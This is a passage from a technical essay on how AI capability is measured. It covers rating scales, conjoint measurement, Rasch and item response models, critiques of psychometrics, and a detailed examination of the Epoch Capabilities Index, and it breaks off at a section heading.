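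Unlike the other approaches, this one gives a reason to choose between the scales for the three models. Suppose that each match is an attempt to break into a computer system that model A defends, that attackers use A, B or C, and that attempts are independent and every break-in does the same damage. If an attacker gets one attempt, the expected number of break-ins is the win rate against A, which is 0.5 for A, 0.67 for B and 0.8 for C. If the attacker can continue until the first failure, the expected number is P/(1 − P), which is 1, 2 or 4, the same as the Bradley-Terry strengths. The step from B to C is therefore smaller than the step from A to B for a regulator who expects one attempt, but twice as large for a regulator who expects attackers to continue until they fail. A tournament organiser who wants even matches may prefer Elo ratings, because a given difference in rating means the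 same odds at every level.

In this example, the numbers depend largely on facts about attackers, which people can investigate. But someone has to name the purpose, and a developer who wants to look cautious or impressive can name one that gives the curve it wants. A scale can also be useful without being valid. Pedersen and colleagues imagine a survey that asks people how many Beach Boys records they have bought. The answers would probably correlate with age and so help to predict heart disease, but they would not measure anyone's health.

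A measure can be poor even when its purpose is clear and everyone shares it. For decades, researchers used measures of "probative value" to compare ways of running police line-ups, and concluded that witnesses should see suspects one at a time instead of side by side. The finding shaped guidelines from the US Department of Justice, and by 2013 a third of American police precincts used sequential line-ups. Later researchers found flaws in the measures. When they used measures from signal detection theory, which separates a witness's ability to tell people apart from their readiness to pick someone, they did not find the claimed advantage.

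### How temperature got its scale

Temperature is the most encouraging precedent for measuring AI capability. Testing whether mercury expands evenly seems to require a thermometer that is already trustworthy. The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang describes how scientists escaped this circle through what he calls epistemic iteration. They started with the bodily sense of hot and cold, and built instruments that agreed with it well enough to be credible but gave finer and steadier comparisons. They then used the instruments to correct the original sense, built theories on the readings, and used the theories to build better instruments. They could also check one kind of instrument against another, such as a mercury thermometer, which relies on the thermal expansion of a liquid, against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which does not. Metrologists now define the kelvin by fixing the value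 of a physical constant.

Chang's account is an answer to the conventionalist, because in each round scientists had empirical reasons to prefer one scale to another. But those reasons are easier to recognise afterwards, and a regulator who has to act in an early round does not know which of the current scales later researchers will keep.

Early thermometer makers also had two advantages that AI evaluators lack. One was a set of fixed points outside the instruments, such as the freezing and boiling of water. Identifying these points took a lot of careful experimentation, but measuring water's temperature did not change how water froze or boiled. Benchmark builders, by contrast, tend to choose questions that separate current models, and developers train new models with those benchmarks in mind. An evaluator can store an old model and use it as a reference, which helps to set the scale's unit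 and zero point.

But fixed points do not determine the spacing between them. If evaluators set model A at 0 and model C at 100, model B scores 33 on the strength scale, 50 on the Elo scale, 56 by win rate against A and 44 by win rate against C. Mercury and alcohol thermometers similarly disagreed between their fixed points.

Thermometry's other advantage was that the common liquids gave roughly the same readings, so scientists could treat the differences as distortions to explain and correct. Measures of AI often produce curves of different shapes. For example, an index of benchmark scores rises roughly in a straight line while the length of task that the same models complete keeps doubling. People also agreed fairly well about which of two objects felt hotter, but experts disagree widely about how capable the same AI systems are.

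AI evaluators have some advantages over psychologists. They can reset a model and run it again thousands of times, and it does not get tired or remember the last test. They can also remove parts of it to see what changes, which psychologists could not do to a person. Language models' error in predicting text also falls fairly regularly as developers add computation. No theory yet connects these regularities to useful work, but one that did might eventually do for capability what thermodynamics did for temperature.

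### Doing without a true scale

Another response is to give up the search for a correct scale. A deflationist about AI capability holds that the phrase stands for a loose bundle of things people care about, and that the only quantities are the measures themselves and the formulas that convert one into another. On this view, we can ask whether Elo ratings rise linearly with time, or whether they are more useful than strengths for a given decision, but there is no further question of which scale shows how capability really grows. This position is attractive because it assumes very little. Someone who says that C beats B at odds of 2 to 1 on a given set of tasks has reported everything the matches showed.

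Deflationists have to concede, however, that some scales are bad. If a company scored its models by how many words they produce per second, it could double a model's score by running it on more chips. Almost everyone would say that the model had become faster but no more capable. If "capability" meant only what the adopted scale measures, this judgement would be as arbitrary as the scale, and it clearly isn't. The ordinary concept is definite enough to rule out some scales, even if it isn't enough to decide among the rest.

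People can often compare gaps as well as rank things, and these comparisons may rule out some scales that get the order right. Most people would agree that the gap between a program that cannot write a sentence and one that can draft a contract is larger than the gap between two consecutive versions of the second program. A scale implies the opposite if it gives the first program zero and more than doubles the second program's score from one version to the next, because the increase is then larger than the older version's whole score. There may still be a good reason to use such a scale, for instance if it counts hours of work and customers pay by the hour. But that reason supports a claim about hours, and anyone who uses it to support a claim about capability would have to explain why the common judgement about the gaps is wrong.

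Pedersen and colleagues discuss a similar case from personality research. Ordinary speakers understand "Anna is more extroverted than Debbie", but "ten times more extroverted" has no settled meaning, so a psychologist who wants to say it has to supply a technical definition and show that the definition is useful. "Ten times as capable" also needs a definition and a justification. A rule-maker could define it as winning at odds of 10 to 1 against a stored reference model on a published set of tasks. Evaluators could then check the claim without settling what capability is, but the rule-maker would still have to explain why the public should care about winning on those tasks.

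## Testing whether the data support more than a ranking

Laying rods end to end gives evidence about their lengths that a ranking does not. Nobody can do the same with AI models, because two weak models working together do not make one model with the sum of their capabilities. Campbell and his committee concluded for much the same reason that psychological attributes could not be measured. But the economist Gérard Debreu in 1960, and the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey in 1964, showed that differences can be measured without combining the objects.

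### Trading models against tasks

Their theory, additive conjoint measurement, applies when two factors together produce a result that people can rank. Here the factors are the model and the ease of the task, and the result is a success rate. Suppose a weak model succeeds on medium tasks exactly as often as a middle model does on hard ones. The step from the weak to the middle model then offsets the step from medium to hard tasks. If the step from medium to hard tasks also offsets the step from the middle model to a strong one, the two gaps between models are equal.

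The theory asks whether there are numbers *f* for the models and *g* for the tasks such that one pairing has a higher success rate than another exactly when its sum *f* + *g* is larger. Such numbers exist under five conditions:

- Ordering: evaluators can rank all pairings of model and task by success rate, allowing ties, and the ranking is transitive.
- Independence: if one model does better than another on one task, it does so on every task, and if one task is easier than another for one model, it is easier for all of them.
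- Double cancellation: if two particular comparisons between pairings hold, a third one must hold too.
- Solvability: for any change of model, some change of task offsets it exactly.
- The Archimedean condition: no gap is infinitely larger than another, so enough repetitions of a small step will exceed any large one.

Evaluators may then replace *f* with *af* + *b* and *g* with *ag* + *c*, using the same positive *a* in both, but may make no other changes. Models and tasks each get an interval scale, and the two scales share a unit. As in the example of the rods, the choice to add is still a convention, since multiplying 2^f by 2^g would represent the same facts.

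Solvability and the Archimedean condition assume an endless supply of models and tasks, so evaluators cannot test them directly with a finite table. They can instead check a hierarchy of further cancellation conditions that the mathematician Dana Scott identified in 1964.

### A table that no spacing fits

In these invented success rates, every row rises from left to right and every column rises from top to bottom, so independence holds.

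| | Hard tasks | Medium tasks | Easy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | .10 | .35 | .50 |
| Middle model | .30 | .45 | .65 |
| Strong model | .55 | .60 | .80 |

The weak model does better on medium tasks than the middle model does on hard ones (.35 against .30). The middle model does better on easy tasks than the strong model does on medium ones (.65 against .60). If additive numbers exist, then

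f(weak) + g(medium) > f(middle) + g(hard)

f(middle) + g(easy) > f(strong) + g(medium).

Adding the two lines and cancelling f(middle) and g(medium), which appear on both sides, gives

f(weak) + g(easy) > f(strong) + g(hard).

The weak model should therefore do better on easy tasks than the strong model does on hard ones. In the table it does worse (.50 against .55), so no additive spacing fits. Converting the rates to odds or logarithms would not change this, because the argument depends only on their order.

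All three tests compare a better model on a harder task with a worse model on an easier one. *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (Michell, 2008) shows that only comparisons of this type can reveal anything beyond order. The rankings of models and tasks already imply that a strong model does better on an easy task than a weak model does on a hard one.

If the weak model's rate on easy tasks were .56 instead of .50, the contradiction would disappear. Values of 0, 2 and 6 for the models and 0, 3 and 8 for the tasks would then put all nine sums in the right order, as would 0, 1 and 6 for the models and 0, 4 and 9.5 for the tasks. The strong model's lead over the middle one is twice the middle model's lead over the weak one in the first solution and five times in the second, but it is larger in every solution. The step from hard to medium tasks must be larger than the step from the weak to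 the middle model, because the weak model's rate on medium tasks (.35) is higher than the middle model's rate on hard tasks (.30). It must also be smaller than the step from the middle to the strong model, because the middle model's rate on medium tasks (.45) is lower than the strong model's rate on hard tasks (.55). Even a small table can therefore support a claim about which gap is larger, and more models and tasks would narrow the range of possible ratios.

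### Rasch, two-parameter and Mokken models

Real success rates depend partly on luck, which the original theory leaves out. Item response models include it by making the probability of success depend on an AI model's ability, θ. They usually assume that only one ability matters and that, for a given ability, success on one task does not affect the chance of success on another.

The simplest is the one-parameter model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. Each task has a difficulty *b*, and the probability *P* of success satisfies

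log(P/(1 − P)) = θ − b.

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the task as the opponent. Raising θ by 1 multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on every task, so the curves relating ability to success all have the same slope. Perline, Wright and Wainer (1979), in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, point out that the right-hand side adds a person's ability to a question's easiness. So if the model holds, abilities and difficulties lie on interval scales with a common unit.

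Under the Rasch model, the number of correct answers captures all the information about ability in the results. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof of the converse: if the total score is a sufficient summary of ability and answers are otherwise independent, the Rasch model must be true. Anyone who treats a benchmark average as a complete summary of an AI model's ability is therefore assuming the Rasch model, usually without testing it.

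The two-parameter model gives each task its own slope *a*, so that log(P/(1 − P)) = a(θ − b). Suppose one task has slope 1 and difficulty 0, and another has slope 2 and difficulty 0.5. A model with θ = 0 succeeds on the first task 50% of the time and on the second 27% of the time. For a model with θ = 2, the rates are 88% and 95%. The second task is harder for the weaker model and easier for the stronger one, so independence fails. The formula still determines θ up to the choice of unit and zero, but only because the analyst has assumed the formula's shape. *Microstate Response Model* (2026) makes the general point that a coordinate that only improves fit is not a measurement scale.

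Robert Mokken's 1971 non-parametric model assumes much less. Each task's curve must rise with ability and must not cross the others, but it can otherwise have any shape. Evaluators can then rank models and tasks without learning the distances between them.

| Model | Each task's curve | Scale for ability, if the model holds |
|---|---|---|
| Mokken | Rises, and does not cross the others | Ordinal |
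| Rasch | Logistic, with the same slope for all tasks | Interval, with a unit shared with task difficulty |
| Two-parameter | Logistic, with its own slope | Interval, but only given the assumed curve |

Multiple-choice questions cause a further difficulty, because a model that guesses among four options succeeds a quarter of the time however weak it is. Perline and colleagues note that this violates the Rasch model, but it need not violate double cancellation. If every task has the same 25% floor, success still rises with θ − *b*, and conjoint measurement allows any increasing curve. Mixing multiple-choice and open-ended questions can violate both the Rasch model and double cancellation.

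### Michell's charge and the replies

Michell calls psychometrics, the science of psychological testing, pathological because its practitioners neglect to show that the attributes they measure are quantitative and fail to acknowledge this neglect. He found that their textbooks list a single dimension, independent answers and the shape of the curve as assumptions, but omit the assumption that ability is a quantity. When a model fits badly, researchers blame one of the listed assumptions or discard the questions that don't fit. Michell argues that by discarding enough questions, they could build a test that fits any model.

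In *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) reply to an earlier version of this charge. They accept it for classical test theory, which defines a person's true score as the average over imagined repetitions of the test and so rules out almost nothing. They argue that item response models are different because researchers regularly test and reject them. The hypothesis that ability is a quantity cannot be tested in isolation, but this is true of scientific hypotheses in general. They also defend the Rasch model as a probabilistic form of conjoint measurement, the theory Michell recommends.

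Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, argues that a model's good fit is weak evidence of quantity. He cites responses to test items based on Piaget's theory of child development, which fitted the Rasch model even though the theory puts abilities in order without assigning amounts to them. He thinks researchers can test quantity separately from order by accepting the other assumptions and checking the cancellation conditions.

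Michell also objects that the Rasch model depends on luck for its distances. If an evaluator removed all luck, each model would solve every task up to its level and none above it. This pattern, known as a Guttman scale, gives only an order. Better experiments would make the measurement impossible, whereas in other sciences they improve it. He says the distances are like planets that an astronomer seems to see through a haze, but that vanish when the haze clears.

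For AI, this objection is weaker when reliability is part of what people want to know. A company that runs a model a million times cares how often the model fails, so the randomness in the model's answers is part of what the test should measure. But a developer can change that randomness through the model's settings, which could change the distances between models on the scale without changing their order.

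Borsboom and Mellenbergh also reply, relying on realism about quantities, that an ability could be a real quantity even if success rates are not additive. For example, a question might mislead clever people into looking for a complicated answer, so that they find it harder than a second question, while less clever people find the second one harder. They add that if slopes can take any value, it would be a remarkable coincidence for all of them to be exactly equal.

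This gives a scientist good reason not to give up on a quantity when double cancellation fails. It is less useful to a regulator, who needs positive evidence before basing a rule on the size of a gap between models. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) takes a position both sides could probably accept, which is that fitting a Rasch model does not automatically produce a conjoint representation, though it could in principle.

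### Sampling error

The violation in the table of invented success rates depends on three comparisons, each with a difference of .05. Suppose those are the true rates and evaluators estimate each one from 100 independent attempts. The standard error of each difference is about .07, so chance will often reverse at least one comparison, and the violation will show up less than half the time. With 800 attempts per rate, it will show up more than nine times in ten. Chance can also produce violations in data that are truly additive, especially where two rates are nearly equal.

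Perline and colleagues met this problem in two sets of human data. One recorded nine yes-or-no facts about 490 released prisoners, such as whether they had a job. The other came from an intelligence test that 1,094 Danish recruits had taken, and Rasch himself thought this data fitted his model well. The researchers examined every three-by-three table they could form from the results. They counted only the tables that could show a violation, and only in the direction that order does not already guarantee. Double cancellation failed in 690 of 2,916 tables for the prisoners (24%) and 625 of 5,586 for the recruits (11%). An earlier study of loudness had found rates between 0.2% and 2.6%. Perline and colleagues could not attach statistical significance to their percentages, and the tables overlap, so one cell distorted by chance can cause many failures.

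The prisoner data also passed an overall test of fit to the Rasch model, although six of the nine items failed a test of whether their difficulty was the same for high and low scorers. Yet the Rasch abilities correlated at .997 with those from a program that searched for the best additive scale without assuming Rasch's curve. Two methods can therefore agree almost perfectly on an additive scale even when the data are not additive.

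Later statisticians developed proper significance tests. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Significance Tests* (2023) describes one for the Rasch model, which uses the fact that, under the model, the row and column totals of the answer table contain all the information about abilities and difficulties. A computer generates many random tables with the same totals as the real one, and the researcher checks whether the real table looks unusual among them. A single Rasch model for men and women fitted 316 people's answers to 24 questions about verbal aggression worse than chance would explain (p = 0.03).

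Perline and colleagues could not get independent answers by asking one person the same question repeatedly, so they grouped people by total score, which is justified only if the Rasch model holds. AI evaluators can reset a model and run it again, so they can estimate each success rate directly. But if a column stands for a whole class of tasks, they also need to test many tasks from that class, because repeating one task doesn't measure performance on the others.

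### Tests on AI data

A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no test of double cancellation on AI benchmark results. Researchers have studied the weaker conditions more, though often for other purposes.

There is fairly good evidence that benchmarks rank models in a stable order. *ZipBench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shortened more than 100 benchmarks, and the short versions ranked models almost exactly as the full ones did, with an average rank correlation of about 0.98. But a short test can reproduce a long one's ranking even if, on both tests, the same gap in scores reflects different gaps in capability at different points on the scale.

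It is less clear whether a single ability explains that order. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) hypothesise in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* that one ability dominates because all language models learn by predicting text from the internet. Their method, which builds on Mokken's, measures how well any increasing function of the results on one question predicts the results on another. It identifies faulty questions efficiently but uses only information about order.

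*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) instead rates tasks on 18 separate scales of demand, such as logical reasoning and knowledge. In the paper's example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low and a surplus in the others does not compensate. A single sum of abilities could not represent this. The rubrics also partly supply a theory of what makes a task difficult, which Michell thinks psychometrics lacks. None of this shows whether the steps between levels are equal.

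Truong and colleagues come closer to testing the Rasch model. The model implies that results on any two questions should not be negatively correlated, and they use this and related signs to find faulty questions in nine benchmarks. Experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the flagged questions. Like the practice Michell criticises, this method counts poor fit against the question rather than the model, but expert confirmation is a much better reason to remove a question than poor fit alone. Non-negative correlations provide little support for the Rasch model itself, because Mokken's model also predicts them, and so does a model with several abilities if these are positively correlated and none makes any task harder.

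Task difficulty can also change with how a task is presented. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fitted one-, two- and three-parameter models to language models' answers on different language versions of two benchmarks. Under the one-parameter model, the rank correlation between task difficulties in two languages averaged about 0.5. A scale built from the English version may therefore not hold for the Thai version.

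*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) looks for a ratio scale in what it presents as an informal check. It compares the abilities of 12 AI systems when different language models serve as the reference for task difficulty. On a ratio scale, changing the reference should multiply every ability by the same factor. A high correlation between the sets of abilities would not be enough to show this, since Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures, for example, are perfectly correlated but not proportional.

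### A testing procedure

Evaluators who want to claim more than a ranking can work through four checks:

1. Transitivity. Look for cycles in head-to-head results that luck would not explain. A ranking by average score on a fixed set of tasks cannot contain cycles, so it passes automatically. If cycles persist, report the pairwise results without an overall score.
2. Dimensionality. Divide the tasks by subject, format and language, and see whether the models keep the same order in each group. If they do not, report a separate scale for each group.
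3. Cancellation. Check independence first and then double cancellation, using many repeated runs. Borsboom (2010), in *Testing & Measurement*, an online discussion, suggests searching for three-by-three tables in which the first two inequalities hold and testing the third. The analysis should allow for the number of tables searched. If double cancellation fails, or the data are too few to tell, report only a ranking.
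4. Slope equality. Fit the Rasch and two-parameter models to part of the data and compare how well they predict the rest. If the slopes are close to equal, the Rasch scores are a reasonable interval scale. If cancellation held but the slopes differ, an interval scale may still exist with a different curve, and the evaluators should look for it before they compare gaps.

Analysts should report the strongest type of scale that passes the checks, along with the models and tasks they tested. If they removed any tasks, they should explain why and repeat the checks with those tasks restored. If the scale passes only without those tasks, its equal steps may be a result of the selection.

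## Building a capability index from benchmark scores

Checks such as double cancellation work best when every model attempts every task, but published results are rarely that complete. Developers test new models on new benchmarks and drop old benchmarks once scores approach 100%, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no test in common. A capability index is meant to make such models comparable by estimating one number per model from whatever results exist.

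The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a well-documented example of an index built from benchmark scores. Its publisher is Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the statistics behind the index. Google DeepMind funded the paper and two DeepMind researchers co-wrote it, though Epoch AI's *Overview* calls the index an independent Epoch product.

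### Fitting the curve

The index rests on one equation for the score of a model *m* on a benchmark *b*:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The link function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The formula is the two-parameter item response model with a whole benchmark in place of a single question. The slope is steep when a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

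Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their software starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty on large values, known as regularisation, keeps a few odd results from producing extreme estimates. The fit does not use release dates or training computation.

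The method can place two models with no benchmark in common on one scale by using a third model that was tested on both benchmarks. Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 50% on the easy one, model B scores 80% on the easy one and 5% on the hard one, and model C scores 30% on the hard one. Inverting the curve turns a score *p* into log(p/(1 − p)), which is the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. If the easy benchmark has difficulty 0, then A is at 0 and B is at 1.39. B's 5% puts it 2.94 below the hard benchmark's difficulty, so that difficulty is 1.39 + 2.94 = 4.33. C is 0.85 below that, at 3.48.

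### Two freedoms and two anchors

Many sets of numbers fit the scores equally well. Adding the same constant to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the gaps C_m − D_b unchanged. Dividing every capability and difficulty by a constant *k*, and multiplying every slope by *k*, also leaves every prediction unchanged, because

kα_b(C_m/k − D_b/k) = α_b(C_m − D_b).

The data cannot determine the scale's zero or unit, which statisticians call a problem of identifiability. (Slopes must stay positive, because a negative *k* would reverse the scale and give better models lower numbers.) If the curve is right, the result is an interval scale. Ho and colleagues set the zero and the unit by fixing one benchmark, a common-sense reasoning test called WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. The estimates changed little when they used other benchmarks instead.

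The public index uses two AI models as anchors instead, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the paper's raw units, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. A gap of 0.84 raw units therefore becomes 20 points, which makes one raw unit worth about 23.8 points:

ECI ≈ 130 + 23.8 × (C − 1.81).

The conversion is approximate because the paper's scores and the public index come from different fits, with different data and, by now, different statistical methods. Comparing converted scores with those Epoch AI listed in September 2026 shows roughly how large the error is.

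| Model | Raw score in the paper | Converted score | Epoch's score, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 130 | 130 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 136.7 | 137.6 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 141.2 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 150 | 150 |

Ho and colleagues found that the best available score rose by about 0.55 raw units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which converts to about 13 points a year (11 to 16). Epoch AI has since reported 14 points a year from September 2024 onwards. The two estimates cover different periods, so their closeness doesn't confirm much.

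### The current method and the latest scores

Epoch still uses the same curve but now fits it with Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of a single best estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the software initially treats all capability and difficulty values between −50 and 50 as equally likely. It sets the scale's zero point by requiring the difficulties to add up to 0, and its unit by requiring the slopes to multiply to 1.

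The new method also allows for noise that varies between benchmarks and shrinks near the ends of the scale. The standard deviation around an expected score μ is 2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ)), where σ_b is the benchmark's noise level. With σ_b at 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, but only 2 points at 99%. The index includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores outside that range are weak evidence of how capable it is.

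Finally, the software rescales each plausible solution so that the two anchor models score exactly 130 and 150. The anchors therefore have no uncertainty on this scale, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. GPT-5's actual capability is still uncertain, even though it is an anchor. If it did unusually well on its benchmarks, the error would enlarge the unit used to score every other model. In Epoch's September table, GPT-5.1, which is close to an anchor, has a 90% interval of 148.6 to 150.8, while a small model from 2023 with a score of 54 has an interval of 33 to 72.

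Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro have the highest scores in that table, at 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8) and 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9) respectively. These scores are too close to rank the two models with confidence. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 held the record at 174, according to Globaia's *The Acceleration*, a site that charts AI trends from Epoch's data.

Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever it adds results, so a model's score can change without anyone retesting it. Globaia puts GPT-4 at 122, four points below Epoch's September figure. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 in Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 153.06 in the September table. A law with a cut-off of 153.5 would have covered Gemini 3 Pro at the first score but not at the second.

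### How the link function sets the spacing

In the example of models A, B and C, a rise from 5% to 30% on a hard test counts as a bigger step than a rise from 50% to 80% on an easy one because of the choice of a logistic curve, and the four scores alone don't establish this. The curve is flat near 0 and steep in the middle, so raising a score near 0 takes a larger gain in capability than the same rise in the middle. Other curves would give the steps different sizes. The cumulative normal curve, which some psychometricians use, has a similar shape with thinner tails. A straight line counts every percentage point equally.

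| Link function | Step from A to B | Step from B to C | Second step divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.39 | 2.10 | 1.5 |
| Cumulative normal | 0.84 | 1.12 | 1.3 |
| Straight line | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.8 |

All three curves fit the four scores exactly, but which step was larger depends on the curve. More tests could in principle distinguish the curves. The logistic curve predicts that A would score about 1% on the hard benchmark and C about 97% on the easy one, while a line clipped at 0 and 100% predicts 0% and 100%. But differences of that size are hard to detect in real benchmarks. Some have faulty answer keys, which keep even a perfect model below 100%, and guessing raises the scores of weak models on multiple-choice tests.

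Ho and colleagues made this comparison on their own data by replacing the logistic curve with a clipped straight line. The line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores and the logistic curve 86.4%. Mean squared error also slightly favoured the line, but two information criteria, which weigh a curve's fit against its number of parameters, favoured the logistic curve. Ho and colleagues conclude that both perform similarly well, which supports using either to predict scores. The result gives less support to the estimated spacing of capabilities, because the comparison measures how well the curves fit and doesn't report how the gaps between AI models change.

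Both versions also assume that the benchmarks' curves differ only in position and slope. If a rise from 20% to 40% took much less capability on a coding test than on a geography test of the same difficulty and slope, some of that difference would end up in the models' capability estimates. Giving each benchmark its own curve shape would remove this problem, but if the curves could take any rising shape, the index would show little more than the order of the models, as in Mokken's statistical model.

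### Are equal gains equally impressive?

Epoch AI's *FAQ* states that the scale is linear and that, in theory, a 10-point jump should be "equally 'impressive'" from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. In the equation, this means that a 10-point gain always multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor.

The factor by which a gain multiplies the odds differs between benchmarks. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty on Epoch's scale, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A ten-point gain multiplies the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI. Between 140 and 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The equation implies that equal gains multiply the odds on any one benchmark by the same factor.

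C can be converted to a strength S = e^C without changing any predicted score, just as Elo ratings can be converted to Bradley-Terry strengths. But o1-mini, at C = 2.16, is 53% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the C scale and only 40% of the way on the S scale.

People's impressions don't clearly support equal spacing either. In a separate fit that includes older models, capability rises by about 0.6 raw units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 1.0 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but Ho and colleagues note that many people found the later jump less impressive. They suggest that the many notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made that jump feel smaller, or that sparse data make the early estimates unreliable. A third possibility is that the index stretches the upper part of the scale compared with what people mean by "impressive".

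Epoch says in its FAQ that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. For example, when Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate. At that rate, ten points mean a fourfold increase. This adds six minutes to a two-minute horizon and six hours to a two-hour one, gains that a regulator worried about long unsupervised tasks would not consider equal.

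### Benchmarks written for current models

Benchmark builders tend to write tests that separate current models, and this tendency carries over into the index. Epoch prefers benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, so the difficulty of the tests it adds roughly matches the ability of the best current models.

This creates a problem if new benchmarks differ from old ones in more than difficulty, for instance by separating models over a narrower range of capability. The slopes can account for that difference, but the software has to estimate them from models tested on both old and new benchmarks, and it assumes that all the benchmarks' curves have the same basic shape. If that assumption is wrong, a change in the benchmarks can look like a change in the models' rate of progress.

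The mix of skills that an index measures can also change. Suppose models improve by 10 units a year in mathematics and by 2 in vision. An index that weights the two equally rises by 6 units a year. If mathematics benchmarks become more common and the weight on mathematics reaches three quarters, the index rises by 8 units a year, even though the models are improving at the same rates as before. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so a shift of this kind might explain part of the disputed acceleration in 2024.

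Developers can also train for the tests or publish only their best results. Epoch AI answers the charge of selective reporting by saying that it runs its own evaluations and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which publish results whatever the outcome. It concedes that developers can train for the tests, and mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to proprietary ones than they are. The paper found only a small and statistically insignificant advantage on benchmarks whose results major developers report. These replies address inflated scores but not the changing mix of skills, which would distort the scale even if every developer avoided both practices.

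### Sparse data and a single dimension

A complete table of 179 models and 38 benchmarks would have 6,802 scores, and Ho and colleagues had just under a fifth of them. Old and new models are often connected only through chains of intermediate models and tests, as A and C were connected through B, and errors can build up along the chain. Difficulty estimates are least certain for the newest benchmarks. When nearly every model scores close to zero on a test, there is no way to tell from the scores how far its difficulty exceeds the models' capability, and Ho and colleagues think their method tends to overestimate the difficulty.

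Using one score per benchmark makes the index depend partly on the arbitrary grouping of questions into benchmarks. MMLU, a general-knowledge test with about 16,000 questions, counts as a single score. Splitting it into two tests of similar difficulty would roughly double its influence on the index, even though no model's answers had changed. Building the index from results on individual questions would avoid this, but many benchmarks don't publish them.

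Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot capture an AI model's capabilities, and that they assumed one for simplicity. Their prediction errors show where the assumption fails. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than they predicted from its general capability, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different skills. They also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch, who found a second dimension in nearly the same data that combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, and named it "Claudiness".

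For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single index number accounts for 81% of the variation on average. But Epoch acknowledges that highly specialised models may receive low scores, so a model that is outstanding at one dangerous task and mediocre elsewhere could stay below a general cut-off in a safety rule. Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A rule about cyberattacks would do better to use the cybersecurity index, which draws on many tests that the general index leaves out.

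### Evidence for the index

The best evidence that the index measures something beyond its own benchmarks comes from a comparison with time horizons from the organisation METR, which measure how long a task an AI model can complete. Ho and colleagues took the models with a METR time horizon, used about 60% of them to fit a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, and checked the line on the rest. The R², the share of variation that the line explains, was 0.85. The median was 0.62 across the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same test. A few of these benchmarks had a higher R² than the index, but each of those had data for 13 models or fewer.

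The result is also fairly robust to the choice of benchmarks. Across 100 refits of the model, each with benchmarks dropped at random, the median rate of progress was 0.54 raw units a year, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. This check can detect reliance on a few unusual tests, but not a bias that most of the tests share.

Neither result establishes how the scale should be spaced. The straight line relates the index to the logarithm of task length, so it supports even spacing only if each doubling of task length is assumed to count the same. If the scale were measured in minutes, the paper's formula would put o1-mini about 15% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5 instead of 53%. Correlations are also poor at detecting differences in spacing. The raw scores of the 17 notable models that the paper lists correlate at 0.99 with their own exponentials, the S values above. The evidence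 therefore supports the order of clearly separated models and the use of the index to predict scores and horizons, but claims about the size of gaps still depend on the chosen curve.

### A composite with chosen weights

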